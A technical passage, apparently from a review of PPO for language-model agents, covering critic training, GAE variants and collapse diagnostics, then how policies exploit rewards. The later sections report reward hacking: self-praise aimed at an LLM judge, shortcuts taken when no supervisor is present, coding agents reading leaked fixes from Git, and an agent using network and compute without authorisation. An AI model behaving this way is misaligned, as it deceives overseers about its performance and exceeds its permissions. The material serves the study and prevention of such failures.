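Either of two changes prevented the collapse. The first was a warm-up phase that trained only the critic. In the main experiment it lasted 30 training steps, or 7,680 actions on the phones. The second was to initialize the critic to predict 0.1 for every state. This worked about as well and led to faster learning, because the policy could start training immediately. Beechey and colleagues still recommend a warm-up in case the constant is badly chosen.

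A critic that predicts the same value for every state doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones, but it does no harm. With a discount of 1 and no intermediate rewards, the temporal-difference error is zero at every step before the last. If the critic predicts 0.1 and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the final error is 0.9 after a success and −0.1 after a failure. PPO then makes the actions in successful episodes more likely and those in failed episodes slightly less likely.

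#### Value pretraining

Developers can compare a critic with a constant one by calculating its explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{R}_t - V_\phi(s_t))}{\text{Var}(\hat{R}_t)}.$$

A critic's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are constant. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes early experiments at ByteDance in which the critics' predictions were often negatively correlated with the rewards. A negative correlation makes the explained variance negative, so these critics predicted worse than a constant would.

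ByteDance fixed this with value pretraining, a longer form of warm-up that Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, had developed for mathematics problems. It has four steps:

1. Keep the policy fixed, for example at the imitation policy, and generate many responses.
2. Train the critic to predict the reward that each response actually earned.
3. Stop when the critic's loss is low and its predictions explain enough of the variation in reward.
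4. Save the critic and start the PPO runs from this copy.

Yuan and colleagues initialised the critic from a trained reward model, as is common in RLHF. A reward model is trained to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose its scores rise from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as an answer gets longer, and the answer then earns an average reward of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the four advantages are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. PPO then reinforces the early parts of an answer and discourages the later parts, regardless of their quality. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, answers became much shorter as soon as PPO began, and accuracy fell.

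An agent's critic usually starts from an ordinary language model, so it may not have this bias. Value pretraining still raised UI-TARS-2's rewards on browsing tasks throughout training.

An inaccurate critic also harms training when a system crash cuts an episode short, because GAE normally uses the critic's prediction in place of the reward the agent might still have earned. Beechey and colleagues got faster learning and a higher final success rate by assuming this reward was zero. Although this assumption is too pessimistic, its error is predictable.

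A new critic does not always cause a collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues, who developed turn-level PPO, also gave their critic a new output layer and mention no warm-up, yet none of the PPO runs in their main comparison collapsed. Their token-level runs used $\lambda = 1$, which makes the critic's errors average out and may have protected those runs.

### Credit over thousands of tokens

Even a well-trained critic has to connect a reward at the end of an episode with decisions made much earlier. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 90% of the final reward after ten turns, but the same discount per token leaves only about two billionths after 2,000 tokens. Four commands of ten tokens each would still leave 67%, which may be why Wang and Ammanabrolu's TextWorld agent lost only 12 percentage points with the same discount.

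A low $\lambda$, like a discount, weakens the direct link between an action and a distant reward. An accurate critic can make up for a low $\lambda$ but not for a discount, because a discount changes the value the critic is supposed to predict.

The difficulty is that many implementations also use $\lambda$ to train the critic. They replace the actual reward in the critic's loss with the target

$$V^{\text{target}}_t = V_\phi(s_t) + \hat{A}_t.$$

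With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, in the critic's target for a token 100 steps before the end. Almost all of the rest comes from the critic's predictions for later tokens, so any errors in those predictions carry over into the target it is trained on.

#### Decoupled GAE

Yuan and colleagues solved this with decoupled GAE, which uses two values of $\lambda$. It trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so that every token's target is the reward that followed, and calculates the policy's advantages with $\lambda = 0.95$, which makes them less noisy. Value pretraining and decoupled GAE together raised PPO's score from 5.6 to 49.0 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

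Li, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, report that token-level PPO diverges unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1. The two results are compatible if a lower $\lambda$ is safe only with an accurate critic, since they don't describe pretraining the critic.

#### Length-adaptive GAE

A fixed $\lambda$ also treats a reply of 50 tokens and a reply of 10,000 in the same way. *VAPO* (2025), another ByteDance study of mathematics problems, sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the response:

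$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The GAE weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \ldots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which this formula sets to $\alpha l$. UI-TARS-2 uses $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives the following values.

| Length in tokens | $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ | Distance at which a surprise loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 3 tokens |
| 400 | 0.95 | 14 tokens |
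| 1,000 | 0.98 | 34 tokens |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 346 tokens |

Compared with a fixed value of 0.95, the formula lets credit travel further in sequences of more than 400 tokens and less far in shorter ones. But in any long sequence, the final surprise still has almost no direct effect on the first token, because its weight there is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or two billionths. Early decisions therefore get useful credit only if the critic is accurate, so length-adaptive GAE depends on the other two methods.

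*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) calls the formula an intuitive heuristic and suggests that other rules might work better. It also questions whether the critic can predict accurately for lines of reasoning that differ from those it was trained on.

### Turn-level PPO

Li, Zhou and colleagues' turn-level PPO avoids long token sequences because its critic makes only one prediction per turn. The table shows average rewards, and "collapsed" marks a failed run. The study doesn't mention an imitation stage.

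| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

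GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed in three of the five settings. Token-level PPO completed all five, so the critic seems to have mattered more for stability than the choice between token-level and turn-level PPO. Turn-level PPO mainly raised the reward.

PPO's more varied batches could explain part of the difference between PPO and GRPO on WebShop. Each PPO batch contained 256 different shopping requests, while GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 16 requests. Batch variety can't explain the difference on Sokoban, where both methods made 16 attempts at each of 32 puzzles.

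Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from collapsing on WebShop. They stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and removed the KL penalty, but neither change prevented the collapse. Using more requests with fewer attempts at each only delayed it. They conclude that GRPO fails because it gives every turn the same credit and because its estimates are noisy. Both explanations are plausible, but switching to PPO changes both the credit assignment and the noise, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

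Slight changes to PPO's two learning rates could make training unstable or cause it to fail. Li, Zhou and colleagues settled on $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic, and Wang and Ammanabrolu found the same pair best in TextWorld. Halving both rates lowered success after 30 rounds from 90% to 78%. A critic that learns too slowly estimates values for an earlier version of the policy, so the advantages computed from it are out of date.

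Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that PPO worked best with one attempt per task, because the critic then learned from a wider range of tasks. To get more out of each batch, they recommend splitting it into smaller updates before reusing its episodes.

### A search agent whose output format broke down

Token-level PPO can also collapse long after the critic's first updates. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) describe one failed run in detail in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, without an imitation stage, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model had to put each search query between angle-bracket tags so the software could find it.

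The first signs of trouble came at steps 243 and 247, where the probability ratios of formatting tokens, such as angle brackets, had begun to vary widely. Most of the tokens that PPO clipped were formatting tokens. At step 247 the model's output also contradicted itself, describing a pain as both worsened and improved by eating. After step 250 the model followed the required format less and less often, so its searches failed. Between steps 250 and 300, the advantages varied widely and the share of valid commands fell sharply. The gradient then grew very large and the success rate collapsed.

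PPO's clip doesn't prevent such large gradients when a token's advantage is negative. Suppose a bracket had a probability of 0.05 when the model generated the batch, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised it to 0.5. The probability ratio is now 10. With a negative advantage, PPO uses the unclipped term, so the bracket's gradient is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. Formatting tokens appear in every reply, so their errors can add up quickly.

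The cause of the collapse is uncertain. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues blame both the critic's errors and the unstable ratios. But the collapse may have caused the critic's errors, since the agent was by then producing text unlike anything the critic had seen. An imitation stage might have helped, because the GRPO search agent described earlier wrote garbled commands only when it had no warm start.

#### Averaging the ratio over a turn

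The first part of their remedy replaces each token's ratio with the geometric mean over the turn:

$$\rho^{\text{turn}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the turn. If one token in a reply of 50 has a ratio of 10 and the others have a ratio of 1, the mean is only 1.05. Li, Zhou and colleagues' turn-level ratio, which omits the root, would be 10.

This change made the gradient smaller by several orders of magnitude, but the success rate still dropped sharply at times. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues therefore added a second step. They calculate $C$, the part of the gradient that clipping removes, and use its size to shrink the update:

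$$g_{\text{new}} = \frac{g_{\text{turn}}}{\max(\lVert C \rVert, 1)}.$$

If the removed part has size 50, the remaining update shrinks to a fiftieth of its original size. A large $C$ indicates the model has moved far from the version that generated the batch, so the data are less reliable. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues first released the method as ST-PPO and now call it SO-PPO.

In results averaged over three runs on two sets of search questions, ordinary PPO improved quickly and then collapsed, while SO-PPO stayed stable. In a mathematics experiment, PPO declined late in training even with conventional gradient clipping, which limits the size of every update, while SO-PPO kept improving. These experiments support the explanation that unstable ratios cause the collapse, but they don't rule out the critic as a cause, because none of them tested a better critic.

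Training on outdated data does not always hurt learning. When Beechey and colleagues increased the number of phones from 8 to 32, each batch contained more outdated episodes, but their agent learned just as well. However, they used a critic warm-up and tested only eight tasks.

### The echo trap and loss of variety

Training can also fail because the attempts become too similar, which *RAGEN* (2025), a study of multi-turn reinforcement learning, named the echo trap. The model trains on its own output, so a phrase that once led to success becomes more common in the next batch. As the attempts grow alike, their rewards stop varying and provide less information about which actions are better, and the policy gets worse.

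GRPO can make this worse when rewards are not just 0 or 1. Suppose four attempts in WebShop earn 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which produces advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would produce the same advantages, so GRPO weights a trivial difference as heavily as a large one. PPO with an accurate critic would give the first group advantages of about 0.01 or less, unless the software rescales them.

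*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related failure in a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. When its developers cut each recorded episode into several training examples that shared long stretches of text, reinforcement learning collapsed quickly. Using only one turn from each episode solved the problem. The training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one ratio for a whole response, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

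#### Entropy during training

Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy because it concentrates probability on actions that have worked.

PPO's clip adds to this effect. With a clip range of 0.2, a token at 1% probability can rise to only 1.2% before its updates stop, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. VAPO and UI-TARS-2 therefore raise the upper limit, a technique called clip-higher. They keep the lower limit tight so that PPO doesn't push unlikely tokens towards zero.

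Falling entropy doesn't always predict a collapse. In UI-TARS-2's browser and game training, entropy often rose as rewards improved. When the agent could also use external tools, entropy fell steadily and the score still rose. Li, Zhou and colleagues also doubt that loss of entropy caused their GRPO failures, but their evidence is mainly the spread of rewards, which isn't the same as the variety of the model's actions.

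### PPO compared with GRPO and RLOO

Wang and Ammanabrolu's TextWorld comparison also covered harder games, a larger model and Reinforce++, another PPO variant that has no critic. The figures are success rates.

| Task and model | Before training | PPO | RLOO | Reinforce++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy games, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Harder games, 1.5 billion | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
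| Easy games, 7 billion | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Harder games, 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

PPO had the highest success rate in every row, tying with RLOO on easy games with the larger model. The smaller model won only 1% of the harder games before training. Wang and Ammanabrolu describe the other three algorithms as collapsing in this setting, but it would be more accurate to say that the model never started to learn with them.

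The comparison probably favours PPO somewhat, because Wang and Ammanabrolu report a systematic search for good settings only for PPO, and their step limits are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, PPO reaches 0.80 on the easy games with a limit of 12 steps and 0.88 with 16, while the base model's 0.15 was measured with the 12-step limit. The difference in limits could account for only eight of the 37 points by which PPO leads RLOO.

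#### Why other teams succeed with GRPO

Many developers train capable agents with GRPO, and several conditions seem to help, including a reward for partial progress. Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym's programming tasks. The model scored 4% before training, 4.2% after training with a reward that required every test to pass, and 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. The evaluation covered only 25 tasks, but the difference is large.

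Partial rewards give GRPO more groups in which the attempts earn different scores. They also shorten the delay between an action and its reward, which should help PPO too, but PPO's results were uneven. On another set of TextWorld games, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO reached 41% with a reward only at the end, 29% with a reward about every three steps, and 58% with a reward at almost every step. With RLOO, the result rose from 35% to 55% at either of the higher reward frequencies.

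The agent also needs enough turns to succeed. GRPO did not improve the SWE-Gym agent with ten tool calls per attempt, but with 40 calls and a higher limit on response length, the agent's score rose from 4% to 22%.

Large batches also help, as do the extensive supervised training and careful task selection that Amazon and NorthCUA's developers used. Wang and Ammanabrolu's small TextWorld model had none of these in the comparison with PPO.

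GRPO can even score higher than PPO once its updates are stable. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues applied their method of shrinking unreliable updates to GRPO and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions with a search tool. It averaged 55.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for SO-PPO, so a critic isn't always necessary. Ordinary GRPO was unstable on their search questions, but so was ordinary PPO, which means that having a critic doesn't guarantee stability.

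### Warning signs and tested remedies

The success rate can stay high until the policy is already damaged, so it gives little warning of collapse. In the failed search run, the probability ratios of formatting tokens became unstable only a few steps before the format broke down. Developers can track these ratios separately from those of other tokens, along with the share of valid commands and the size of the gradient. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to pause a run.

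Explained variance is most useful at the start, when a value below zero means the critic needs more training before the policy changes. A rapid fall in response length can indicate the bias that Yuan and colleagues found, but it needs checking against the success rate, because responses can also shorten as an agent improves. UI-TARS-2's reasoning became shorter in browser tasks while its rewards rose, because the agent learned to choose the right action with less deliberation. The spread of rewards between attempts at the same task is the most direct measure of the echo trap.

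Researchers have tested only some of the remedies separately, and often not on agents. Removing decoupled GAE alone from *VAPO* lowered its AIME score from 60 to 33, and removing length-adaptive GAE alone lowered it to 45. Those experiments used single-turn problems and no imitation stage. ByteDance used both GAE methods in UI-TARS-2, but value pretraining was the only critic technique it ablated.

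Critic warm-up and the constant starting prediction were each tested separately on a phone agent. The geometric mean was tested separately on a search agent, where it reduced the instability but did not remove it. Wang and Ammanabrolu also got steadier training curves in TextWorld with a stronger KL penalty, which is easier to try than any change to the critic.

Keeping only the final model is unsafe even with these remedies. Ordinary PPO produced its best search agents before the collapse, so developers who had not saved checkpoints from that period would have lost them.

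## How policies exploit the reward

A policy exploits the reward when it raises its score without doing the task better. This can happen because PPO maximises the score developers measure, which is only a proxy for the task they care about. Exploitation is harder to spot than a collapsing run, where the reward falls, because the policy can get worse while its reward keeps rising. How a policy exploits the reward depends on where the score comes from.

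| Source of the reward | How it scores an attempt | Example of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network trained on human comparisons predicts which answer people would prefer | Starting most replies with the same word because the network favours it |
| Model acting as judge | A general language model reads the output and grades it against instructions | Adding praise for the output to the output itself |
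| Programmatic check | Fixed rules or software tests decide whether the attempt succeeded | Copying a published bug fix that someone left in the project's files |

### Weak rewards and exploited rewards

The reward may contain too little information to learn from, so a poor result after reinforcement learning doesn't prove exploitation. In their SWE-Gym experiment with GRPO, Wang and Ammanabrolu also tried rewards based on tests that language models had written. The agent scored 4% before training.

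| Reward during training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Progress on tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small model | 7.2% |
| Progress on tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The all-or-nothing reward was weak, because most groups of attempts earned only zeros.

The agent may have scored low with model-written tests because the tests were too inaccurate to guide it, or because it learned to pass them without fixing the program. A flat reward curve would suggest that the tests were a weak reward, while a rising curve with no progress on the real tests would suggest exploitation. Wang and Ammanabrolu give only the final scores, so their experiment shows that model-based rewards were less useful here, but not that the agent exploited them.

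With 25 test tasks, the gaps between 4.2%, 7.2% and 9.3% could easily be due to chance. Even the best reward's 18-point lead is only about two standard errors. Wang and Ammanabrolu also measure SWE-Gym results by the proportion of tests passed, the same quantity they trained that agent on.

More frequent rewards don't always help. In the TextWorld experiment with PPO, success stayed at the base model's level even with a reward about every three steps. Partial rewards also let a policy score points without finishing the task, as the WebShop agent did by buying products that were nearly right.

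### Over-optimising a learned reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far PPO can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. The policies first learned from human demonstrations for two epochs. The researchers then optimised the proxy score with PPO or best-of-n sampling and tracked the gold score.

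Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the imitation policy. The gold score, which starts at 0, followed

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b' d),$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are constants that depend on the reward model. In each formula, the first constant sets the early gain and the second sets how quickly further optimisation cancels it.

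Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d = a'/(2b')$. For PPO, the condition is $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats. A slightly better reward model, with $b = 0.35$, would move the peak to 2.24 at 41 nats. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance.

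Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts per question, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO improved answers and over-optimised at much larger KL divergences than best-of-n sampling did. Nakano and colleagues had suspected over-optimisation in WebGPT, where PPO moved much further from the imitation policy than best-of-64. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold-score curves looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached the higher gold score.

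#### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the problem. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. A decline requires something else, such as errors that grow for unusual answers.

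#### What later work changed

Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

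Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

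where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Finding the best of $N$ random answers costs about $\log N$ nats and gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which explains the first limit. The second arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about the rest.

If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the useful KL divergence from 2.6 to 8.7 nats. The maximum gain less than doubles, from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

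Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, rather than PPO. PPO can increase KL divergence without improving the reward, so developers can't use these figures directly as stopping points for PPO.

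### A counselling model that began replies with "Okay"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in a recent model. They used a variant of GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

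| Training reward | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, final | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the reward came only from the reward model, the reward model's score rose throughout training, while both benchmark scores rose and then fell. About half of the decline on MindEval, the counselling benchmark, came from the part that measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic language.

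After supervised fine-tuning, almost none of the counselling model's replies began with "Okay". By the end of reinforcement learning, about 60% did, because the model had learned to use the opening as a shortcut to higher reward. One such opening is harmless, but the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not penalise the habit across conversations. In the story task, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

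These runs used a GRPO variant, but the same reward model would encourage the same behavior under PPO. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes similar behavior in ordinary PPO runs. The policy inserted impressive technical words into meaningless text, or wrote at length about the topic without answering the question. When asked to compare prices in the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it discussed Caribbean travel but left out the comparison.

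#### The same decline over several turns

Baldo and colleagues then let the counselling model hold longer conversations, in which it wrote up to four replies to a patient played by another language model. The reward model scored each reply given the preceding conversation, so it could now penalise repetition. The episode's reward was the average of these scores. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept increasing.

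A language model also grades MindEval, so the benchmark could have flaws too. GLM 5.2 graded the main results and had also proposed the penalties, so its scores could favour the penalised run. With a different grader, Kimi-K3, the run without penalties still fell from 3.85 to 3.54, while the run with them ended at 4.06. The decline therefore doesn't depend on one grader, although ratings from human counsellors would be stronger evidence.

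The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They retrained it with about 15,000 added pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the discovered habits. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will resist exploitation during reinforcement learning.

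### Influencing a model that acts as judge

A judge can grade tasks for which no one has collected preference data, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting its prompt. But its errors can be very easy to trigger. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter judge compared the policy's answers with reference solutions. The policy ended up writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently rewarded even though they contained no reasoning. The remedy was to train the judge on examples of these openings.

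Stronger judges may be harder to exploit. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to mislead small judges with deceptive formatting and false calculations, while GPT-4o resisted these tactics. The result concerns formal reasoning, where a judge can check each step, and may not extend to judging whether a website task succeeded.

#### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a policy to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's command. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 7,000 selected examples, followed by GSPO. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the reward was five times the average rating. If all five ratings were 3, raising two of them to 4 would raise the reward from 15 to 17.

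The policy learned to put favourable comments inside its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's prompt. These additions raised the judge's ratings without making the simulation more accurate.

The developers made three changes:

- They combined the judge's ratings with the results of a rule-based program, in a ratio of nine to one.
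- They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so praise there would earn nothing.
- They removed the policy's reasoning and passed only the marked prediction to the judge.

Training with the combined reward was stable, but the developers don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after each change. They also tried a reward based on a judge's verdict on whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. The policy didn't exploit this reward, but it barely improved because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

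#### Several votes from one judge

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a system that counts an attempt as successful only if repeated queries to a judge all agree. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of failures and correctly accepts 90% of successes. If its errors are independent, requiring it to accept an attempt three times reduces false acceptances to 0.8% but correct acceptances to 73%. Voting protects better against random errors than against exploitation, because output that reliably misleads the judge will be accepted all three times. The survey describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem.

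### Flaws in programmatic checks

Flattery can't raise a reward computed by fixed rules, but the rules may reward the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds. The agent receives an observed reward, while the researchers separately calculate a hidden one that measures the intended behaviour. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO and no imitation stage.

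In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The policies learned to step on and off a single tile instead. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area, but the observed reward includes the penalty for taking it only when a supervisor is present. The table gives approximate rewards after training.

| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
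|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion, two of three runs | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |

Before training, the models scored poorly on both measures and showed no such gap. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the gap arose because the models could already read the grid and reach the nearest reward, so GRPO reinforced that behaviour before the models had tried the intended one. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks stopped before fully converging.

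Several changes failed to help. Crediting individual steps more precisely with GiGPO led to the same behaviour. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it, and showing the model ten past steps instead of two made no difference. A small entropy bonus had no useful effect, while one ten times larger made the output incoherent. PPO's critic would probably not have helped either, because it can't assign credit to a strategy that the policy never tries.

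Demonstrations of full laps in Boat Race might lead the policy to the better strategy, because completing laps earns an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the loop earns. In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, the shortcut earns more reward when no supervisor is present. Demonstrations of the safe route could delay exploitation there, but further training would still push the policy towards the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao did not test either idea.

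The prompts didn't state the goal of each task, so the agents may have just been following the only instructions they had. In a test without training, telling a large model to complete laps raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without being told. Unclear instructions therefore explain part of the problem, but no agent was trained with the goal stated in its prompt.

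#### Programming agents that find the answer

Programming agents can earn the reward by finding an existing solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an agent that used Git to look up the fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Another agent copied working code from a folder that an earlier build had left behind. These behaviours appeared both in training and in evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, so leaked solutions can also inflate benchmark scores.

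*One to More, More to One* (2026) distinguishes solution leakage, in which an agent finds an existing solution, from verifier exploitation, in which it changes the tests or the software that runs them. If the leaked solution is correct, even perfect tests will accept it, and the reward will reinforce searching for an answer instead of diagnosing the bug. Switching from GRPO to PPO would not remove this incentive, because the same result would earn the reward under either algorithm.

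*Let It Flow* warns that brittle tests and vague task descriptions cause valid solutions to fail and faulty ones to pass, which can teach an agent to exploit the tests. The paper also reports that ROME sometimes took actions unrelated to its task during reinforcement learning, using network access and computing power without authorisation.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling a model not to exploit its reward may fail. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with GRPO exploited its grader 49.8% of the time with the prompt used in training and 53.6% of the time with a prompt that explicitly prohibited exploitation. Adding a term to the training objective reduced the rate to almost zero under every prompt tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

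#### KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty stopped the policy from moving further from its starting point, much as ending training early would, and it allowed a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result may depend on PPO's other settings.

The best KL-penalised policy reweights the imitation policy's episodes by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a genuine solution and an exploit that earn the same reward keep their relative frequency. This suggests that the penalty should work well when the imitation policy already finds genuine solutions much more often than exploits. Suppose it solves a task in 30% of attempts and finds an exploit in 0.01%. The best policy would then use the exploit in about one in 3,000 rewarded episodes. If the imitation policy solved the task only once in a million attempts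 and found the exploit just as often as before, the best policy would use the exploit in 99% of rewarded episodes. Better demonstrations can therefore reduce exploitation by making genuine solutions more common before PPO begins.

Even with a KL penalty, training favors exploits that earn more reward than genuine solutions. With $\beta = 0.05$, an extra reward of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio of exploits to genuine solutions by 7.4. Baldo and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, as did Çağatan and Zhao, yet their policies still exploited the reward. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but it would also have restricted useful learning.

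#### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint from before performance began to fall. In counselling, Baldo and colleagues' best checkpoint without penalties scored 3.69, compared with 3.37 at the end of training. Early stopping needs no change to PPO, but it needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward, and frequent testing of agents can be expensive.

Early stopping also gives up any improvement later training could have brought. With evolving penalties, the model's final score of 3.80 was higher than the best score without them. And early stopping can't help if a policy learns the wrong strategy from the start, as in Boat Race.

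#### Stronger programmatic checks

Developers can protect a programmatic check by removing leaked answers and keeping the tests out of the agent's reach. *Maco-RL* deleted revealing Git history, build files and duplicate copies of the source code, and restored the original tests before scoring. *One to More, More to One* describes a stricter procedure. The agent works without access to the final tests, then the trainer applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, so edits to the old environment can't affect the score.

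Cleaning the environment does not stop an agent with internet access from downloading a published fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) therefore recommends also recording the agent's commands, network access and file changes so that developers can detect prohibited methods.

Finding every leak by hand is difficult. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search its training environments for ways to cheat. The agent found many that had not been observed during training and that the existing clean-up had missed. This search adds work for every new environment, and strict controls can block legitimate actions, such as reading documentation online. Programmatic checks work only for tasks whose results a program can verify.

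#### Evolving penalties

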